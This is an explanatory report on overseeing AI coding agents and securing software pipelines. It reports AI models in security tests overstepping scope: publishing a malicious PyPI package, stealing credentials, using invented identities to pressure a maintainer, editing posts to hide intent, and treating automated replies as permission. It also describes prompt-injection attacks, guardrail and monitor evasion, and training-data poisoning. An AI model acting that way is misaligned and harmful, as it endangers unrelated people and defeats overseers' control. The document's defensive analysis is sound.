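According to Apollo's report, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts from its own agents each week. That is one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Other software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and people then read about 50 a week. This is about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

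These numbers don't measure how many flagged transcripts contained real harm, or how many harmful ones the monitors missed. Fifty transcripts could be enough to find the worst problems if they are well chosen, but that depends almost entirely on the automated filters, so the human readers provide little independent check.

Reading transcripts afterwards can't undo a deletion. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore also built automated reviewers, which judge an action before it runs.

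OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can edit certain files and run local commands without asking. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact, then allows or refuses the action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The second agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

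The sandbox also helps with the base-rate problem. With OpenAI's proportions, the monitor in the invented example would check 72,000 actions a day instead of a million. It would raise about 72 false alerts instead of 1,000, and about 11% of its alerts would be real. This assumes all ten harmful actions have to leave the sandbox.

Auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also lets routine actions through and sends the rest to a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first is fast and cautious, and blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. The second reasons more carefully about the actions the first flagged, which reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but lets a few more dangerous actions through. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those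 explanations cannot persuade it to allow a dangerous action.

Both companies have published error rates for their own products. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* also gives a second-hand report of an outside test of auto mode. The test used 128 scenarios based on routine maintenance tasks, such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs, and varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage a mistake could do.

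| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent overstepping its task | 9.7% | Not given |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections that run code or leak data | 0.7% | Not given |
| Anthropic's auto mode | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | Not given | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its task | 17% | Not given |
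| Anthropic's auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | Not given |
| Anthropic's auto mode | Outside test on maintenance jobs | 81% | 19.8% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products, but auto mode did worse on real oversteps than on synthetic leaks. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one example, the user said "Clean up the PR", and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

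The outside test concentrated on ambiguous requests like this, which probably explains part of its much higher figure. Its results also depend on which actions the testers counted as acceptable, and an AI model made the first judgement on each case. The 81% is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it suggests that auto mode works poorly when users give vague instructions.

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be far too high for alerts that people have to read, since it would produce 4,000 false alarms a day in the invented example. The rate is workable for an automated reviewer because the agent handles most refusals itself by trying a safer approach. Claude Code turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session.

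In other tests, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it improved even on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic also commissioned a separate evaluation from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Auto mode could add little protection, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without it.

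Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a security guarantee and that testers misled it into approving some commands. They also say it should not count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. A company worried about that kind of insider also needs other monitoring, including monitoring of the model's reasoning.

### What human approval catches

The traditional alternative is to have a person approve each action. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, then reported 97% in August 2026. These high rates don't prove that users click without reading, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests.

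A better test is to show people a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused.

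Fatigue seems to be part of the reason. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. Auto mode's results did not change with session length.

Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. A maintainer protecting their own release would probably do better than 13.6%. Still, the gap is so large that a company should not rely on routine approval to catch much.

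Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different kinds of work.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who carefully review their agents' code don't necessarily review their agents' actions as carefully. Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often, so awareness training alone may not fix the problem. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific, and their sample doesn't represent all developers, but the comparison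 between reviewing code and approving actions is between two habits of the same people.

The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely made up for this by watching the agent as it worked. They tended to give agents small tasks and check the finished result. Checking afterward is reasonable for code, which a developer can reject, but not for an action that has already deleted a database or sent a password to a stranger.

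Frequent approval requests also lead people to remove the control altogether, so a company that requires approval for everything may have less oversight than one that requires it rarely. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and OpenAI noticed a sizeable minority of its own staff allowing every command that began with "python".

Human approval works better when a company saves it for decisions that matter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise ranking actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and having the system's designers, not the agent, decide which ones need approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that checkpoints belong where a refusal can still change the outcome. If the agent keeps working while it waits for a decision on one action, it may take others that depend on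 it before a person refuses that action.

The repository agent, for example, could read public code and run tests in a sandbox without asking for approval. A maintainer would have to approve publishing anything that draws on private code, and would see exactly what was about to become public. Asking for approval of whole plans may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read plans.

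Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because someone making three important decisions a day is in a very different position from a tester facing a fiftieth routine request.

### Checking the monitor

A company also needs to know how often its monitor is wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends having people judge flagged cases to estimate false alarms and judge a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses.

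Measuring how many harmful actions a monitor misses is difficult when harm is rare. In the invented example, the monitor misses one harmful action a day among about 999,000 unflagged ones. Analysts who read a random thousand of these every day would find a miss about once in three years. They can improve their chances by reading more of the riskier actions, such as those that touch credentials, and then weighting the results to reflect the agents' normal mix of work. They can also plant known dangerous actions in recorded sessions, as Apollo did, and count how many the monitor catches. This gives an answer within days, but only for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

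## How do AI agents put the software pipeline at risk?

Once a release includes the repository agent's work, any harm from that work spreads to customers, who never see the agent and rarely inspect an update before installing it.

### From source code to installation

| Stage | What happens | What an attacker gains by tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Developers write code and store it in a repository | A flaw that every later stage copies |
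| Dependencies | The project pulls in packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python | Code that runs inside the product without appearing in its repository |
| Review | A maintainer or an automated reviewer accepts or rejects each change | A harmful change that carries somebody's approval |
| Build | Machines test the code and turn it into a package | A product that differs from the code people reviewed |
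| Release | The project uploads the package with a publishing credential | The power to publish anything under the project's name |
| Installation | Users' machines download the package, often automatically | Whatever access the user's account has |

One compromise reaches many users because nobody repeats the earlier checks. A developer who installs a package doesn't review its source, and the package may bring in dozens of others that the developer has never heard of. Many packages run a script during installation, so harmful code can act before anyone opens the program. Build machines spread the compromise further because they may reinstall the same packages many times a day.

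Tampering at an early stage has to survive review and testing. An attacker who steals a publishing credential skips both.

Agents now work at every stage of the software pipeline. They install packages, tools and instruction files, run jobs inside build systems, and write and review code. The repository agent does all three kinds of work in a single task when it installs dependencies on a build machine to test a patch it has written. Agents are also products that other people install, and they have suppliers of their own.

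### Packages, skills and tool servers

Language models sometimes write code that calls for packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. Of the packages the code called for, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

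An invented package name is harmless until somebody registers it and uploads malware. The attacker has to guess which names models will invent, but the same study suggests this is feasible. When the researchers repeated a sample of prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came up every time.

The models in that study are several generations old. Current agents can check a registry before they install anything, and an agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can correct itself. But once an attacker registers the missing name, the install no longer produces an error, and a check that the package exists will pass.

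Agents also install skills, which earlier software never used. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. People share skills through public marketplaces, including ClawHub, which serves users of the personal-agent software OpenClaw. Two security companies examined these marketplaces in early 2026 and got very different results. Koi Security, in *ClawHavoc*, counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%, and attributed nearly all of them to one campaign. Snyk, in *ToxicSkills*, confirmed 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, or about 2%.

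Different samples and different standards of proof probably explain much of the gap. Both companies sell protection against this problem. Neither percentage measures how often people install a bad skill, since one popular skill may have more users than hundreds of obscure ones. But even 2% is a high rate for a marketplace whose products can run commands on the user's computer.

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned 1,899 open-source tool servers. They found ordinary security flaws in 7.2% and signs of "tool poisoning" in 5.5%. In tool poisoning, the description an agent reads to learn how to use a tool contains text that steers the agent towards something else. A scanner's warning doesn't prove that the developer meant harm, so 5.5% is not a rate of malicious servers.

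Skills and tool descriptions are harder to screen than packages because the harmful part may be ordinary English. Conventional malware scanners look for suspicious code, and an instruction for the agent to send a file somewhere contains none.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent, available as an extension for code editors and as a command-line program that the company publishes on npm. In December 2025, its maintainers set up a second agent, running Anthropic's Claude, to sort new issues on the project's GitHub page. Two months later, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, which developers and build machines downloaded about 4,000 times.

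Security researcher Adnan Khan revealed the flaw (adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*). Anyone with a GitHub account could start the sorting agent by opening an issue. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands on the build machine. Khan tested the flaw on a copy of the repository with his own Anthropic account, and Claude followed the injected text every time.

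The agent could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change the code. However, its job shared a cache (files that build jobs reuse to save time) with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. Anyone who controlled the agent's job could tamper with files that the nightly job would later load, and the nightly job held the project's publishing credentials.

Cline's credentials for publishing nightly test versions could also publish ordinary releases. A separate credential for test versions might have contained the damage. The two marketplaces for editor extensions tie credentials to the publisher rather than to individual products, and Cline used one npm package for both kinds of release. A stranger's issue title could therefore affect the main product through an agent that had no permission to publish anything. This is the confused deputy problem Hardy described,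 with a build system as an intermediary.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent that sorts issues |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan sends two more emails and a message to Cline's chief executive, and gets no substantive reply |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests somebody has tampered with the cache |
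| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and he warns the company |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every publishing credential |
| 17 February | Somebody publishes an altered version with a credential that still works |

Cline's staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active, according to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). They checked their work on a management page that listed no active tokens, but the page did not display the exposed one.

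The altered version, 2.3.0, appeared at 11:26 UTC on 17 February. Its main program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release. The only substantive change was an added installation script that also installed OpenClaw. StepSecurity, a company that monitors package registries, flagged the release 14 minutes later, partly because it lacked a provenance record. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that earlier versions had one. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 and withdrew support for the altered one within minutes, almost eight hours after it appeared.

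The figure of 4,000 downloads comes from Likhith. It counts downloads rather than people, and some probably came from build machines or security scanners. The average was roughly 500 an hour, so a response as quick as StepSecurity's alert would have limited the total to little more than a hundred.

Nobody has publicly established how the intruder got the token. The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* describes the attack as a prompt injection against the sorting agent by someone who found Khan's test before he published it. Khan calls that agent the most obvious way in but thinks it is unclear whether the intruder used it. SafeDep, another security company, also regards the method of theft as unconfirmed. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the flaw but doesn't confirm that this one did. The failed jobs a week before Khan's disclosure fit the prompt injection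 theory well, but they can't show how the tampering began.

Two of the worst failures had nothing to do with AI. Cline left a serious report unanswered for 39 days, and then its staff deleted the wrong token. But the agent made the build system easy to reach. According to Khan, attackers previously had to contribute code, compromise a maintainer or find another weakness in the build process. With the sorting agent, they needed only a free account and a well-chosen title. Rizwan likewise accepts that giving a model command-line access while it handles strangers' text amounts to giving every GitHub user that access.

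### Code that agents write and review

An agent can also weaken a product by doing its normal job badly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested coding agents on 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the model, one agent produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%. About five out of six working solutions had a security flaw. Adding hints to the request about the likely vulnerability did not solve the problem.

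The study's tasks were requests that had led human programmers to write vulnerable code, so they were unusually risky and the result doesn't show that agents are worse than people. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from May 2025, and newer models may well do better. The gap between the two percentages is more informative than either one alone. A team that accepts an agent's patch because the tests pass is checking whether the code works, which is what the 61% measures, and most tests wouldn't detect the missing security.

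An agent can write a flaw of this kind without an attacker's involvement. The flaw then goes through build and release with a valid signature, and customers install it as an ordinary update. Agents may also spread the same mistake more widely than human programmers would, because developers at many unrelated companies send similar requests to the same few models.

Companies increasingly use agents to review code as well, partly because people cannot keep up with the amount that agents write. An agent reviewing an outside contribution reads the contributor's code, comments and explanations, all of which may contain an injection. Cline's response reflected this danger, as the company told Khan it had removed its automated review jobs for proposed code changes as well as issues.

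An AI reviewer that can only post comments poses little direct risk. The risk grows when its approval is enough to merge a change, or when a tired maintainer treats it as enough. A prompt injection that gets such a reviewer to approve a change has the same effect as a stolen maintainer's account, at least for that change.

### When the agent is the product

The software the intruder altered in February was itself an AI agent. Coding agents are attractive targets because they inherit access from the developers who install them. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs of its products, Khan notes, and its editor extension can update automatically. The intruder altered only the command-line version. Cline had successfully replaced the extension's credentials eight days earlier.

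Experts disagreed about how much harm the extra installation did. Rizwan considers OpenClaw legitimate software that poses no security risk. Likhith calls it dangerous to install secretly, since it can run commands, read the user's files and keep a background service running after a restart. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low because the altered package installed OpenClaw without starting that service.

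Plate's point answers most of Likhith's concern about this release. Rizwan goes too far, though, because an agent with full disk access is a risk on any machine whose owner doesn't know it is there. The outcome also depended on the intruder's restraint. The intruder could have used the same token to publish a version that stole passwords, and it would have reached the same machines in the same eight hours.

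An agent has more suppliers than an ordinary program of its size. Its developer may control only the scaffolding, while other companies provide the model and volunteers write the skills and plug-ins. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a tool server that let agents send email, had begun copying every message to an address controlled by the server's developer. The first 15 versions had been harmless, so anyone who inspected one of them before connecting the server would have found nothing wrong, and would then have received the malicious version as an update.

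The model is the hardest part of the pipeline to inspect, because nobody can read its weights the way a reviewer reads code. An attacker might plant documents in its training data that make it misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. Joint research by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published in October 2025, suggests that such poisoning may be easier than experts had believed. About 250 planted documents were enough, even for the largest model tested. However, the poisoning only made the models produce gibberish, and it remains uncertain whether so few documents could teach a model to write subtly insecure code.

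### When the agent carries out the attack

In the cases so far, either a person attacked the pipeline or an agent made a mistake. In 2026, researchers also recorded agents attacking the pipeline themselves during security tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the clearest case. Anthropic gave its models capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor running the exercise.

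In one run, the model Claude Mythos 5 found that the fictional company's setup instructions for developers named a package nobody had registered on PyPI. It published a malicious package under that name on the real registry. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

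The victims had no connection to the exercise, and the model did not know that the security company existed. Early in its written reasoning, the model correctly noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It later dismissed this concern, partly because the machines' date was in 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

Anthropic considers the three incidents in its report closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, because the prompt contained false information. That explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic also concedes that the model went to lengths that should have made it stop. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and while trying to get one it attempted to raise money for a phone number. A test that relies on the model noticing such clues is unprotected when the model explains them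 away.

AISI had a similar experience in July 2026, in the 122 test runs that produced the 19 unauthorised actions mentioned earlier. Its researchers had given seven models a hacking exercise, switched off the developers' filters against cyber attacks and deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the actions came from 10 of the runs and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

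In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also tried to exploit other people's AI coding tools by leaving material for them to read and act on. AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real harm, but it attributes several of the narrow escapes to alert people rather than technical barriers.

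Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that rate is weak evidence about agents in general. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. But some agents broke out of the exercise even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. The instructions could also have been clearer. OpenAI points out that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but AISI acknowledges that it did not specifically tell the agents to leave the open internet alone or to avoid deceiving people.

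AISI followed this up with a simulation in which no real system was at risk, and published the results in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

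Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so part of the rise may reflect more capable models. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because Astra also engaged in various kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than its predecessors. OpenAI's filters were off in these tests too, and AISI warns that a model may behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation.

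OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about Astra. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, and OpenAI describes it as better at staying within its authorised scope. The two findings could both be correct, because few ordinary coding tasks give a model any reason to attack a stranger's software, whereas AISI's exercise set a difficult hacking goal and left a tempting route open. OpenAI's result is more relevant to a company using Astra to fix bugs, and AISI's to one using it to test its own defences.

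Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

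## Which pipeline controls work when an agent writes or ships code?

Most controls that protect a software pipeline are older than coding agents. They check files, accounts and signatures, so they work the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the code. But most show only where a change came from, and an agent with legitimate access can submit a bad change through the approved process.

### What the established controls prove

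A project pins a dependency by recording its exact version and, ideally, a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If somebody replaces the file, the digest no longer matches and the installation fails. Pinning shows that the installed package is the one the project chose, though that package may itself be unsafe. It would have kept users of the postmark-mcp tool server on one of its 15 harmless versions until they decided to upgrade.

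A signature on a release shows that somebody with access to the release key signed that exact file. Customers can detect a file that changed after signing, but they can't tell how the file was made. An attacker who can use the key can produce signatures as valid as the company's own.

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry project that publishes an anti-tampering framework, compares it to an ingredient label on food. When a package turns out to be malicious, a customer can use the list to find the affected products quickly, though the list doesn't stop the attack itself.

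On a protected branch, the code-hosting service blocks direct changes to the main version and requires every change to go through a reviewed pull request. SLSA cites SushiSwap, where a contractor with repository access added code that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor. A second reviewer could have caught it. Review is the only one of these controls in which a person judges whether the change is a good idea.

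Build provenance, the record of how a file was made and from what source, has four levels in SLSA's *Build* track.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, since the record is trivial to forge |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
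| Build L3 | A hardened platform, where builds cannot influence one another and build steps cannot reach the signing key | Tampering during the build |

A package's SLSA level doesn't cover its dependencies, which have levels of their own. The current version of the framework, 1.2, came out in November 2025 and added a Source Track, which covers how each version of the source code was produced (SLSA, 2025). The track's attestations (signed statements) can show whether branch protection was on and whether the required reviews took place. Tracks for dependencies and for the build environment are still drafts.

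### One patch for issue 212

Suppose the repository agent's patch for issue 212 fixes the bug but also does three harmful things. It adds a malicious package that the issue recommended. It changes two lines in a build script, which now downloads and runs a file from a stranger's website. It removes a check on who may read a customer's record, because the agent misunderstood the check's purpose.

| Control | Malicious package | Changed build script | Missing access check |
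|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned dependencies | Reveal the addition, then fix the bad version in place | No effect | No effect |
| Protected branch | Holds the patch for review | Holds the patch, but the script may already have run during tests | Holds the patch for review |
| Independent review | Stops it if the reviewer investigates the package | Stops it if the reviewer reads the build files | Stops it if the reviewer notices what is gone |
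| Build provenance | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Signature | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Bill of materials | Lists the package | May omit the downloaded file | No effect |

If a maintainer approves the patch, the later controls work as designed and help the attacker. The build system builds the approved source, the provenance correctly identifies it, and the release key signs the result. Customers who verify all this can confirm that the file came from the company's repository through its build process, but not that the agent was right to remove the access check. SLSA explicitly excludes code quality from its scope.

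The build script is a special case because the build system runs it during tests, before anyone reviews it. Protecting the main version therefore does not protect the machines that test proposed changes to it.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Two attacks in 2026 showed that a malicious package can have a valid record. In May, an attacker opened a pull request to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. One of TanStack's automated jobs ran the proposed code with the main repository's access, and the code planted files in a cache that the release job later loaded. The planted code then searched the machine's memory and took a short-lived token that identifies the release job to npm. The attacker used the token to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's entry *CVE-2026-45321*.

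The packages' provenance was valid and named the right repository, release job and branch (main). Some reports said it met Build L3, but SLSA (2026) corrected them in its analysis of the attack. npm's built-in provenance reaches L2, which does not require builds to be isolated from one another. A platform that met L3 would have prevented one build from planting files in another's cache. However, the attacker got in because a job ran strangers' code when it should not have, and SLSA does not assess whether a job should run such code.

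The second attack, in June, hit at least 32 of Red Hat's npm packages, which together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that the attacker used a maintainer's account to create temporary branches, each containing a counterfeit release job, and so got around the protected main branch without touching it. The nine branches that BoostSecurity recovered existed for between 1 and 73 seconds.

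npm accepted the packages because of how its "trusted publishing" works. A project tells npm which repository and which workflow file (the file that defines an automated job) may publish. npm checks the file's name but not its contents or its branch, so a new file with the right name passed. The provenance accurately recorded the temporary branch, and nobody checked it. BoostSecurity published early and inferred Red Hat's npm settings from what the attacker managed to do. How the attacker got into the account is also unconfirmed.

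Neither attacker needed an AI agent to get in, but the repository agent already has some of the access they had to obtain. It can write to branches, and if its token also lets it add workflow files, a single injected instruction could make it create a counterfeit release job. The company can stop such a job from publishing by tying publication to a GitHub "environment" that only the protected branch can use. npm then checks the environment's name, and GitHub enforces the branch restriction. BoostSecurity notes that this setting is optional and most projects never turn it on.

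SLSA also recommends rebuilders, independent parties that build the same source on their own machines. TanStack's poisoned cache would not have reached them, and where builds are reproducible, comparing their build with TanStack's would have exposed the difference. Rebuilding would not catch the missing access check, because that flaw is in the source.

### How GitHub confines an agent

GitHub Agentic Workflows let teams write automated jobs in ordinary language that an agent such as Copilot, Claude Code or Codex carries out. They run on GitHub Actions, the company's build and automation service, where by default every program in a job can reach the same files and credentials. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design that assumes an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

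In this design, the agent proposes changes and other programs decide whether to make them. GitHub's *Security Architecture* sets out the order in which a job runs:

1. A compiler checks the workflow before it can run. In strict mode, it rejects any workflow that gives the agent write permission, and it pins outside build components to exact versions.
2. The agent runs in a container (an isolated environment on the build machine) with read-only access to GitHub. It can use only listed tools and contact only listed internet domains.
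3. When the agent wants to open a pull request or post a comment, a tool server stores the request instead of carrying it out.
4. After the agent has stopped, ordinary code checks the stored requests. It drops kinds of action that the team did not allow, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and strips out unwanted links and secrets.
5. A second AI agent looks for leaked secrets and malicious code, and can block everything.
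6. Separate jobs, each with only the write permission it needs, carry out the requests that remain.

The agent's container holds no credentials. A proxy outside it adds the AI model's API key to each request, and a gateway holds the tokens for tool servers. An agent compromised by prompt injection therefore has no credentials to copy, though hostile code in the container may still be able to send requests through the proxy.

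Keeping secrets out of the job is much safer than trying to stop the job from leaking them. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes an attack by the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University on GitHub's Copilot Agent, a separate product from Agentic Workflows. Copilot Agent had a filter for sensitive variables, a scanner for secrets and a network firewall. The researchers got past all three by having the agent encode the credentials and save them to the repository, which it was allowed to do. The redaction step in Agentic Workflows looks for exact matches, so it would probably miss an encoded secret too, but the container should hold no secrets to encode.

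GitHub's sample configuration limits an agent to approved sites, but these include all of npm and PyPI because coding agents need packages. The limit stops the agent from contacting an attacker's own server, but not from installing a malicious package that the attacker has uploaded to npm. To prevent that, the company would need its own list of approved packages and versions, and someone to check additions.

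A separate check should also confirm that no job an outsider can start is able to reach the release key, directly or through shared files. GitHub's agent job loads a cache when it begins and saves one when it ends. The attack on TanStack depended on a release job loading a cache that a less trusted job had written. A company that adopts GitHub's design should therefore build its releases without any cache an agent can write to, and the Cline compromise is another reason to do so.

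### A leak through a permitted comment

*GitLost*, a July 2026 report by Sasi Levi of Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, describes a successful attack on an agentic workflow. The workflow started when somebody assigned an issue, and its agent could read other repositories in the same organisation and post comments. Levi's team wrote an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. An automated rule assigned it, and the agent copied text from a private repository into a public comment. GitHub's guardrails should have prevented this, but Levi got around them by varying the wording.

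The design stopped the agent from changing any code but did not protect the private text. Comments were an approved output, and the leaked text contained no password for a scanner to recognise. GitHub's engineers use "zero secrets" to mean that an agent has no credentials, but private documents can be just as valuable.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes much of the leak to a workflow with too many permissions. That is fair, since an agent that could read only the public repository would have had nothing private to leak. But the repository agent needs to read private code to trace some bugs, so a maintainer would have to handle the public replies.

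GitHub's current documentation also describes an integrity filter that, on public repositories, automatically hides content from the agent unless an owner, member or collaborator wrote it. A trusted reviewer can let other items through individually with a label. With this filter, a maintainer would have to read each stranger's issue before the repository agent could fetch it, so the company would lose some of the time the agent was supposed to save. If the company turned the filter off, it would be left with text cleaning, which removes suspicious links and hidden formatting but not instructions in plain English.

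### Can one model review another's code?

GitHub's second agent runs in its own job, cannot write to the repository, and sees the first agent's proposals without sharing its working environment. This separation is useful, but by default both agents use the same AI engine with different instructions, so they probably miss some of the same problems.

The other threat to its independence is an injection in the text it reviews. When Guan's team put instructions in the title of a pull request, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, a tool for finding vulnerabilities in proposed code, ran commands and posted its own credentials as "findings". Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. GitHub's reviewer has no write permission, but an injection could still cause it to pass a bad patch.

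Using a different company's model for review should help with the blind spots, though there is little direct evidence on how often two models miss the same security flaw. GitHub's documentation gives no miss rate for its reviewer. Scores on general tests can also mislead. Suppose an author agent checks its own work and still leaves 20 flaws in every 1,000 patches. A reviewer that catches 90% of flaws on a general test would leave two of these if it did equally well on them. But a reviewer that is a copy of the author's model might catch only five and leave 15, because these are the flaws the author missed. A company should test its AI reviewer on real flaws that its author agent missed.

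Conventional scanners are useful alongside an AI reviewer because they make different mistakes. GitHub lets teams add Semgrep, which searches code for known dangerous patterns, and TruffleHog, which searches for secrets. An attacker can't use prompt injection to get a patch past either tool, but both will miss a flaw that matches none of their rules.

An AI reviewer is therefore useful for blocking changes, but its approval should not be enough to accept one. The branch rules should require approval from a maintainer whose account no agent can use. This adds little work for a patch that affects one function. The maintainer should read a patch closely if it touches the build system, access checks or dependencies, even when every automated check has passed.

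### What to watch in a release

A new dependency deserves attention even when the patch that adds it is small. The company can compare each release's bill of materials with the previous one and match every new component to an approved change. A component with no matching change entered the product during the build.

Changes to build files and installation scripts are rarer than changes to ordinary code, so alerts about them are manageable. Settings for AI agents belong in the same group. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in build systems, describes how a pull request can add a configuration file that an agent then loads as trusted instructions. The Red Hat attacker also planted agent settings files on working branches, where they would run malware when a developer opened the branch in Claude Code. Removing the bad packages from npm did not remove the files from those branches.

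Unusual releases are often visible in records that companies already keep.

| Release in 2026 | Provenance | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Cline, February | Missing | Earlier versions had it |
| TanStack, May | Valid, from the main branch | The jobs that published the packages had ended in failure |
| Red Hat, June | Valid, from temporary branches | Branches appeared, published packages and vanished within about a minute |

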